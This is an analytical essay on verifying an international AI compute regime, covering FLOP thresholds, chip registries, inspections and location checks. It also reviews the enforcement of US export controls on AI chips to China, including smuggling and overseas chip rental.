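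### FLOP thresholds or limits on use

A FLOP threshold has the great advantage that it requires little judgement. Two governments that distrust each other can agree on what 10^24 means. However, Scher and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. To keep the same models out of reach, a threshold T would have to fall after t years to

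T(t) = T / 3^t

On this estimate, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^23 after two years and 4 × 10^21 after five. After ten years it would be 1.7 × 10^19, which a single H100 at full speed can perform in about five hours. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

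Algorithmic progress is also uneven. By one estimate, the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, reduced the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. A similar discovery could weaken the agreement with little warning.

Treaty drafters can respond by revising the threshold. Miotti and Wasil propose that member states meet at least once a year to do this, and Heim and Koessler recommend a review every couple of months. In MIRI's draft, the director-general can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Since each member has a veto, either the United States or China could block a reduction that hurt its own companies. The treaty would then grow weaker every year, even if every member complied.

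The other response is to slow algorithmic progress, as MIRI's treaty aims to do by restricting research. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative for a long halt. They think governments could monitor compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That argument weakens as AI agents take over more of the research, since a small team with many agents might do work that once needed a large one.

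A training threshold also does not cover improvements that involve no training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can reach frontier-level ability if it uses more compute when it runs. It can attempt a problem many times, reason through it at length, or work inside software that gives it tools and breaks the task into steps. MIRI's draft does not restrict such methods as long as they do not change the model's weights. A hardwired pause would have the same gap, because inference-only chips could still run models for longer on each problem. They could also generate training data for anyone who had kept some of the older chips.

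Limits on use close some of these gaps. Larsen and Dean's cap applies to all the compute a company uses to make AI more capable, so a developer gains nothing by dividing its work into many small runs. The cap also covers the experiments through which researchers find better algorithms. But somebody has to decide what each job is for, and Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define capabilities work crisply. If a company develops a way to make a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, the model becomes both safer and more useful, and under their rule the project counts towards the 15%. This prevents companies from avoiding the cap by calling such work safety research, but it also makes some safety research compete with capabilities research for the same small allowance.

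Lifland and colleagues would avoid much of this judgement by setting minimums for other uses. A company might have to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving customers and 25% on transparent safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that the company had published the code and results of its safety research, with limited exceptions, instead of deciding whether each project really concerned safety. A company that used this compute to improve its models would give the improvement to its competitors, and outsiders could spot a flagrant violation. The disadvantage in an international setting is that useful discoveries would also be available to developers in countries outside the agreement.

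The same proposal would let the government adjust the minimums as it measured how fast AI was improving, preferably with some secret tests that companies could not prepare for. Other limits on use target automated research directly. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies might have to wait at least nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research. IFP, an American think tank, proposes thresholds for specific kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks. Once a company crossed one, it would have an incentive to move compute and staff to other work, such as running existing models and developing new applications for them. These rules would not have to define a term as broad as "capabilities", but an inspector would still have to establish what an AI agent was working on.

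A regime that checks only whether a chip is training or running a model does not have to determine the purpose of the computation. A complete halt to training would be simple for the same reason. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could order one today with almost no preparation, for example by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. But a halt would also stop harmless training. Lui points out that limits on the size of training runs would let some training continue, but are arguably harder to verify than a complete halt. She warns against putting most technical and political effort into the simpler option.

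The choice depends partly on how long the regime is meant to last. Over a single year, algorithmic progress weakens a fixed threshold by a factor of about three, which negotiators could offset by setting it at a third of the level they would otherwise choose. For a regime that short, a threshold is the easier rule to agree on and check, although it does little to limit experiments. Over ten years the factor is about 59,000, which is too large for any initial margin to cover. A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities would also have to keep falling. If companies' compute doubled every six months, holding capabilities compute steady would require lowering the 15% cap to below 4% after one year and below 1% after two. Plans for a long pause therefore need to control the supply of chips or restrict research, and probably both.

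An international compute regime also has to deal with the chips that companies already own. Scher and colleagues reject monitoring only new chips, even though these will soon far outnumber the old ones, because a hidden cluster large enough to train a dangerous model remains just as dangerous when the rest of the world has many more chips. They also would not rely on owners to report their chips, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding some.

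## Could the chips be found and counted?

Inspectors could probably find and count most of the world's AI chips, because nearly all come from a few factories and five companies own the majority. The rest would be much harder to find. How much they matter depends on how many chips a violator needs, which is largely determined by the compute threshold.

### How many chips a violator needs

The number of chips a developer needs is the size of the training run divided by the computation one chip can do in the time available. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, 40% of its rated speed. Over six months (1.6 × 10^7 seconds), that comes to about 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP per chip, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 16,000 chips.

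An H100 draws 700 watts, which Scher and colleagues compare to the average power draw of an American home. A data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI. The 16,000 chips would therefore need some 20 MW, about as much as 30,000 homes. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's treaty, needs only about 160 chips and 0.2 MW, the load of a small building.

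A violator willing to take two years could complete the 10^26 FLOP run with only 4,000 chips, drawing 5 to 6 MW. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed. The estimate behind MIRI's treaty is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. If that is right, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^24 in a little over four years, and inspectors would then have to look for ordinary buildings rather than industrial sites.

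### From lithography machine to data centre

AI chips are made with ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. TSMC uses these machines to produce almost all of the world's advanced logic chips, the part of an AI chip that does the arithmetic. An inspector in a TSMC factory could count wafers, but this would give only a loose upper limit on the number of AI chips, because the same kind of production line also makes processors for phones and laptops. AI chip output also depends on other components, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and memory, rather than logic, as the bottlenecks in 2025.

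Memory supply gives a tighter check on secret chip production. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used over 90% of the supply in 2025. If one of the three firms diverted memory to a secret production line, another customer's deliveries would probably fall short.

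TSMC then joins the processor and the memory into a single package, using a process called CoWoS. *How to Catch a GPU* finds no alternative to TSMC at a comparable scale or yield. The packaging stage is probably the best place to count, because the package is the first object in the chain that is unmistakably an AI chip. An inspector could record each package's serial number there, then check it after testing, again when a company such as Dell or Supermicro builds the package into a server, and again when the server reaches a data centre. The totals at each stage should match once the inspector has allowed for defective parts.

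Chip designers' sales records provide another check. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares five designers by the computing power they shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia had 65.5%, Google about 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and Huawei 3%. These shares can change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it supplies to Google in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as the quarter before.

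Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But Huawei's 3% share of one quarter's shipments was 132,000 H100-equivalents, enough for eight clusters that could each finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in six months. Inspectors who worked only at TSMC and the memory makers could miss chips made in China's own factories, so the regime would need access to those factories too.

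With that access, tracking new chips looks feasible. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that tracking will keep working as the threshold falls, because a chip stays tracked no matter how few a violator needs. If tracking failed, governments could still halt production, as they would under a hardwired pause. But theft becomes more attractive at low thresholds, since the 160 chips for a 10^24 run would fill only 20 eight-chip servers, which one lorry could carry.

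### The chips already sold

Nobody has counted the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch estimates it from company revenues, analysts' reports and press coverage, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Its ownership data for chips sold up to the end of 2025 add up to 20.2 million H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* calls these "chips", but the number of physical chips is different. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article about Epoch's data, reports that the stock's computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, it would have reached about 32 million H100-equivalents by the end of June 2026. Adding up quarterly sales gives nearly the same figure.

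This rapid growth helps inspectors because about 60% of the mid-2026 stock was less than a year old, so the sales records should still be fresh. However, an error of just 1% in the total would be 320,000 H100-equivalents, enough for twenty clusters of 16,000. Such estimates can show roughly who has how much, but they cannot show that a country is complying.

Customs and production records suggest that 72% of the computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investor newsletter that discusses the same data, puts China's share at 18% by number of chips. The figures differ because Chinese buyers have weaker chips on average. An agreement would therefore have to specify whether to count chips or computing power.

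Estimates for China vary with what they include. Epoch's ownership data attribute 1.12 million H100-equivalents to Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips. Adding Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled by the end of 2025 brings the total to about 1.8 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million, but this includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which inspectors would find in other countries.

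To check its figure, ChinaTalk also estimated the total from demand and again got 2.8 million. It assumed that workloads need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents and that 20% of the Chinese fleet is busy at any moment. ChinaTalk considers 10 to 30% plausible, which would give a total between 1.9 and 5.6 million, so the close agreement may be partly luck. ChinaTalk claims to be right only within an order of magnitude. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats even verified data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds.

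The public knows much more about who owns the chips than about where they are. Epoch has confirmed data centres that hold about 15% of the world stock. The other 85% has no publicly confirmed address, but that figure overstates the problem because Epoch looked only at large sites. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, and a government could order them to hand over their addresses. Known companies account for 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Excluding the Chinese share, the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners.

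*How to Catch a GPU* assumes that investigators could trace many of these too. It takes the remainder, on the order of a million H100-equivalents, as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is uncertain because it depends on sales estimates that could be off by several million. Even if it is right, a million would be enough for about sixty clusters of 16,000. The bound is also based on the stock at the end of 2025, and if 5% of the stock remains unexplained, the number of untraced chips will grow as the stock does.

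### Registries, inspections and location checks

A chip registry lists every AI chip with its owner and location. Seven of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares include one. New chips would be registered at the factory, so any that failed to reach their destination would show up as missing. For existing chips, Scher and colleagues would require owners to declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and would check the declarations against several years of sales records. They think even secret government projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Governments could also buy up chips, including broken ones that somebody might otherwise repair.

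No international chip registry exists, but states could start one from existing sales records. Resale would weaken it, because once a chip has passed through several traders, the original sales record no longer shows who has it. Nobody could tell a false declaration from a true one without visiting the site.

Visits could start immediately if governments allowed them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure that none leave. The inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a share x of the registered chips is missing and they ask to see n chips at random, the chance of noticing is

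P = 1 − (1 − x)^n

If 1% of the chips at a 100,000-chip site are missing, inspectors who check a sample of 300 have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 160 are missing, enough for the 10^24 run, the chance falls to 38%, and inspectors would need to check about 1,900 chips to raise it to 95%. That is still manageable at one site. But a violator could take a few chips from each of many sites, and sampling at declared sites can't reveal an undeclared one.

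The number of sites also grows quickly as the threshold falls. *How to Catch a GPU* cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An international inspectorate could visit all the large ones. Scher and colleagues propose moving the chips in the small ones to a manageable number of monitored facilities.

Location verification would let inspectors check remotely where chips are. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives after t seconds is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and using several servers can narrow down the region.

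This method could reveal that a chip registered in Texas is on another continent, but it could not distinguish between buildings in the same city. It also fails if someone extracts the chip's key, because a computer elsewhere can then answer in the chip's place. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought chips would probably need better tamper protection before inspectors could rely on this method. A year later, Scher and colleagues noted that existing chips had no tracking firmware and that owners could decline an update that added it. They suggested bundling the update with security patches. Tracking might then help against smugglers and private owners, but they did not expect it to withstand a determined state.

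### Searching from outside

If a state hides a site, other states can search for it by satellite without permission. This works well for large data centres because satellites can detect their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* compares three sizes of cluster. The table adds how long each would take to perform 10^24 FLOP at the speed assumed above, and when MIRI's treaty would require monitoring to begin. The power loads assume about 1 kW per H100, so a whole site's load would be somewhat higher.

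| H100-equivalents | Load | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Visible cooling equipment | Monitoring begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on such a small building | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 4 weeks | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | By day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9 to 10 months | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole cluster fits in a 12-metre container | By day 100 |

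The treaty's schedule starts with the largest clusters because they could break the limit soonest. But a cluster of 9,000 H100s could still finish a banned run about a week before monitoring had to begin.

The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes largely from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all those below, but there were only four of these. An intelligence agency with better images might do better, and a state that disguised its buildings might hide larger data centres from the program. The largest data centres are getting easier to find as they grow. The computing capacity of the largest known AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Aircraft and drones provide sharper pictures than satellites, but they also show only the outside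 of a building, and a state can close its airspace to them.

Electricity records offer an independent check. A data centre draws a high and almost constant load, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also have constant loads. The United States alone had 137 identified cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 MW. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to all such sites, including every aluminium smelter, to check that none had been converted into a secret data centre. At 0.1 MW this approach stops being practical, because millions of American businesses have loads of that size. Power companies would also have to cooperate, and a violator could avoid them by generating its own electricity.

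The remaining way to find hidden chips is intelligence work. A secret data centre needs researchers, electricians, cooling technicians and suppliers, and any of them might talk. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful to foreign inspectors at every cluster size down to 16 H100-equivalents, a range that satellites cannot cover. They rate the same programmes as only somewhat useful to domestic authorities, who can also search warehouses or pose as buyers of illegal chips. A foreign government that tried this would violate the country's sovereignty.

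Technical surveillance adds less. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster, so intercepting communications reveals little of it, and a violator can disconnect the cluster from the internet. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals could help confirm a suspected underground site, but agents would have to place them nearby. Intelligence agencies already use many of these methods, but they keep secret how small a cluster they can find. A smaller site also has fewer employees who might reveal it.

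*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them. If a state does try, the paper cannot rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000. The 16,000 chips needed for a 10^26 run fall within that range, so inspectors could not be certain of finding a determined government's site even if the threshold were 10^26. If the threshold were 10^24, satellites and power data would be almost no help, and the search would depend on registries, inspections and informants.

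The paper assesses only technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. For example, a method that depends on Chinese power companies giving their records to foreigners might work technically but never be available. The paper also does not consider how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

### Training across many small sites

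These estimates of detectable size assume that a violator needs its chips in one place. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site take many steps alone and exchange updates occasionally. For a model with 10 billion weights, an uncompressed update at two bytes per weight is 20 gigabytes. Sending it over a one-gigabit internet connection takes nearly three minutes, which is far too long after every step but hardly matters once every few hours.

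A violator could then split the 16,000 chips among a hundred sites of 160 each. Each site would draw about 0.2 MW and look like any other small building, and together they could perform 10^26 FLOP in six months. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one. They point out that developers have little reason to spread out their training today, but would have a strong one under a ban. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that training across many data centres would lose very little efficiency, and concludes that a regime must cover small sites too.

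This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, so it is no evidence that frontier models can be trained this way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes models that start-ups have trained across continents, but so far these have at most 10 billion weights. The usual rule is that training takes six FLOP per weight for each word or word fragment in the training data. Training a model of that size on a trillion words or fragments therefore takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about a seventeenth of MIRI's limit and less than a thousandth of 10^26. Larger models need larger updates, and coordinating a hundred sites is harder than coordinating ten.

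Spreading out the chips also creates problems for the violator. If the method wasted a third of the computing power, the run would need 24,000 chips and 150 sites. Each site needs a building, a power supply, staff and a cover story, and each adds another chance of discovery. Suppose every site has an independent 3% chance of being exposed during the run. With a hundred sites, the chance that inspectors find at least one is 1 − 0.97^100, or 95%. But a state that hid the chips in existing military bases or government offices might reduce the risk at each site to well below 3%. At 0.1%, the chance of finding at least one of the hundred sites falls to about 10%.

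Distributed training is therefore a serious problem for a regime that searches for buildings, but much less so for one that tracks chips. The violator still has to obtain 16,000 chips, and a registry would show them missing whether they were in one hall or a hundred basements. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain for this reason. MIRI's draft also applies its limit to any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, so a violator could not escape the rule by splitting up a cluster. Consumer graphics cards would remain a gap, because distributed training might also work on them and *How to Catch a GPU* leaves them out of its analysis.

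Chips sold before a registry begins are the most likely to escape it, and they become more useful as training methods improve. The compute needed for the same training result falls to a third each year, so 5,000 hidden H100s could do next year what takes 15,000 today. If sales continue at the recent pace, a registry that starts a year later will also have about two and a half times as much existing capacity to trace.

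## What has the enforcement of chip export controls shown?

American restrictions on selling AI chips to China are the only large test of compute enforcement so far. Since October 2022, they have covered the kind of chips an international regime would have to control, and the buyers have had plenty of money and a strong motive to evade the rules. Banned chips have reached China in large numbers, yet Chinese developers still have far less computing power than American ones.

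### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the first rule after a year. Heim argues in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that errors in the first rule's technical limits let Nvidia sell slightly altered chips, the A800 and H800, and that these sales made DeepSeek's rise possible.

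| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | BIS revises the limits |
| December 2024 | New limits on high-bandwidth memory and on foreign products made with American technology |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule sorts countries into tiers for chip sales |
| April and May 2025 | The Trump administration restricts Nvidia's H20 chip and announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
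| August 2025 | Some H20 deliveries to China resume |
| December 2025 | President Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy the more powerful H200 |
| January 2026 | BIS starts reviewing H200 applications case by case instead of presuming a refusal |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts the renting of chips abroad and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule; Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China |

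The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to stay within US export limits. It returned to the Chinese market after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists more conditions for the H200: shipments to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive, an independent tester in the United States must check the chips, and the government collects a 25% tariff.

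Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then stopped without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, where the government restricts imports to encourage companies to use domestic processors. So by 2026, both the Chinese and US governments were limiting how many American chips Chinese developers received.

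Advance warning weakened at least one of the rules. Heim reports that news of the December 2024 limits on high-bandwidth memory leaked in July, and that Chinese companies bought enough to meet their needs for the next few years. Negotiations over a compute regime would give much more warning, because everyone would know about the planned rules months or years in advance.

### How many chips got through

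Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and individual-card listings about 400, which implied roughly 100,000 H100s on sale in December 2024. The researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable, and combined them with other public evidence in a probabilistic model. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives the model's range for 2024 as 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips. The median was 140,000, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026).

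Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and investigative reports up to the end of 2025. It then allows for undetected smuggling and for diverted chips that may never have arrived. The resulting median estimate is 660,000, the figure already used in the count of China's chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end is about what investigators have documented, and the true figure could be more than five times as high.

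Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although two countries' trade statistics can also differ for innocent reasons. The individual shipment records that outsiders can examine show much less. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports that C4ADS, an American non-profit, identified 50 suspicious shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, less than half a percent of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures.

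The largest known leak came from TSMC rather than from smuggled Nvidia chips. TSMC made about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips, for a Chinese company that was secretly buying for Huawei. Heim estimates that their combined computing power equals about a million H100s, well above Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling, and says TSMC failed to do basic checks on its customer. BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, a rule for chip factories and packaging firms.

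This case shows a weakness in the plan to count chips at a few factories. TSMC knew how many dies it had made, but not who would get them. An inspector who started counting at the packaging stage could also have missed the dies if Huawei had them packaged elsewhere. Inspectors would have to start counting when the dies are made and track each one to a verified owner.

### Smugglers and investigators

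Court cases provide the best evidence of how smugglers operate. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, finds the same pattern in four federal cases since 2025, with shell companies buying the chips and false paperwork hiding their destination. In the largest case, prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro in March 2026. According to the charges, as reported in AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction, and at least $510 million worth went on to China. Diario TI reports that those diversions took place between late April and mid-May 2025.

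In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of another company, Earthmade Computer. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that he allegedly sent more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. In a much smaller case, prosecutors accused four people in November 2025 of smuggling hundreds of Nvidia chips through a front company called Janford Realtor, according to Maruccia in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. Most of these cases have yet to be tested in court, and one of the Super Micro defendants has pleaded not guilty.

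One purchase in the Earthmade case covered 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, or $280,000 each. At that price, the $510 million in shipments would amount to about 1,800 servers, or 14,500 H100s if each server held eight. That is nearly the 16,000 needed to perform 10^26 FLOP in six months. Prosecutors say the shipments took about three weeks.

The Super Micro defendants also allegedly set up dummy servers to fool auditors. The earlier calculation of how many chips an inspector must sample is valid only if the inspector can recognise a real chip. If a violator can leave convincing replicas in the racks, inspectors have to test whether the chips work.

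Investigations have also been slow. The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese customers, in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Reports put Megaspeed's total purchases at $7.5 billion or more, so it may have bought a great deal before sales stopped. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. Under a compute regime, investigations this slow could easily end after a forbidden model had been trained.

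Some of the delay may have been deliberate. The Treasury Secretary accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. BIS also has a limited budget, which Dennis says is a fraction of the money that moves along the smuggling route. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate passed a bill to reward informants with 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information, but the House had yet to vote on it.

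### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, the controls covered shipping chips but not renting them, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet instead of smuggling them. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026, and about a third, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents, when counting only clusters big enough for frontier training. Three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor held roughly 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI had linked to Chinese tenants.

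The models may preserve traces of this access. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published weights of leading Chinese models and found signs that their developers had trained them on Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100 and H200. The United States has never allowed sales of these chips to China. Fernholz notes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that the developers did not necessarily break the law, because the chips could have been in a foreign data centre.

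The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. If the data centre will not identify its customers, the supplier must assume it needs a licence. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain one. Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is American-owned. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained how it will judge licence applications.

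In ChinaTalk's model, China's frontier compute falls slightly more than a month further behind by the end of 2028 for every additional 10% of the rented compute that the rule stops. BIS would therefore have to stop roughly half of the rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. ChinaTalk doubts that the government will enforce the rule that firmly. It also expects the gap in capability to be smaller than the gap in compute. Chinese companies may also still be able to rent chips inside the United States.

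### Bills on chip location

In early December 2026, three bills to tighten export controls were close to passing but not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include them in the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

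Location tracking may start before the law requires it. Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has since announced that foreign companies renting out its chips must use software that can report the chips' location for government audits.

The Chip Security Act may still require less than its name suggests. Under the version that a House committee passed in March, the Commerce Department could choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" inspections, and would have up to a year to make one of them mandatory, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. The objection is sound, especially given the alleged use of dummy servers, but the department could address it by inspecting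 at random times.

### Did the controls cause a delay?

The best Chinese models are only a few months behind the American ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI measured a four-month gap between open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed ones. The leading open models are Chinese, but this measurement compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. In July the UK AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for two Chinese open-weight models, on cyber tasks only.

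The difference in hardware is much larger. The United States has received about 7.2 times as much of the computing power supplied since 2022 as China has. If China's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's recently has, it would reach the present American level after

ln(7.2) / ln(2.6) ≈ 2.1 years

China is therefore about two years behind in hardware but only about half a year behind in models. Heim explains the difference by comparing China to a company with fewer production lines, which can still make one excellent product but cannot make as many products or serve as many customers. Export controls are better at limiting the total amount of AI work a country can do than at preventing a particular training run.

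The few months between the models are not a measurement of what the controls achieved, because several other things affect the gap:

- Chinese developers can learn from published American methods and train their models on the outputs of American ones. This narrows the gap and could hide a larger effect of the controls.
- American companies may have more money or more experienced researchers, so they might lead even without controls.
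- Huawei's chips, smuggled chips and rented chips replace some of what the controls withhold.
- The rules changed so often that there was never one stable policy to evaluate, and Beijing's own import limits now add to the shortage.

The gap does suggest an upper limit on how far export controls have set China back relative to the United States. If China would not have overtaken the United States without the controls, the setback cannot be larger than the gap itself, which on these measurements is four to seven months after four years of controls. This limit would not apply to an agreement that also stopped American companies, because Chinese developers would then have no newer American models to copy.

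There is also some direct evidence that the controls have made chips scarce. Expansión cites a Financial Times report that black-market prices doubled within a few months in 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in data centres in Southeast Asia, and BIS returned the applications without a decision. Only two of 22 notable models developed in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, so developers evidently still wanted American ones. It is therefore plausible that the controls delayed Chinese developers by some months, but the available figures are not enough to separate the effect of the controls from the other causes.

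### China's own chips

Critics argue that export controls will backfire by giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made this argument when he lobbied for permission to sell the H200. Beijing's decision to hold H200s in Hong Kong is consistent with his argument, since Chinese companies that cannot get American chips have to buy from Huawei.

So far Huawei produces very little computing power compared with the United States. Feith's *AI American Dream* cites IFP's estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s (Nvidia Blackwell chips) in 2026, about 1 to 2% of the American total of 6.89 million. Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and could be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Some of Huawei's recent chips contain silicon that TSMC made for it by mistake.

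Defenders of the controls can also reply that China wants its own chip industry whatever the United States does. China limited imports of H200s that the United States had agreed to sell, so easier access did not make it give up on building that industry. China's low chip output supports the defenders' case for the next year or two. It is weaker evidence about the 2030s. By then, revenue from years of guaranteed demand may have paid for better factories, and much will depend on whether controls on chipmaking equipment hold.

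A compute regime would have to control Huawei's chip output because a single quarter's shipments could supply several secret clusters, even though Huawei may be a weak competitor in an AI race.

### What an agreement could learn

An agreement would have the consent of the country whose chips are in question, which export controls lack. American officials questioned Megaspeed's staff in Singapore with the help of the local police, but they have no such access in China. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that Chinese authorities often ignore the black market. Under an agreement, those authorities would have promised to close it, and inspectors could visit the buyers. Both governments would then oppose traders who smuggle for profit. But if the Chinese government wanted to cheat, it could protect the same traders,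 and the smuggling record would be a fair guide to what they could bring in.

An advantage of export controls is that few states need to cooperate. The United States could begin alone and then needed help mainly from the few countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment. But smugglers moved chips through countries without licence requirements, and the requirement now covers about 45 countries, including the five latest additions. A compute regime would need help from the same transit countries, including some with no AI developers of their own.

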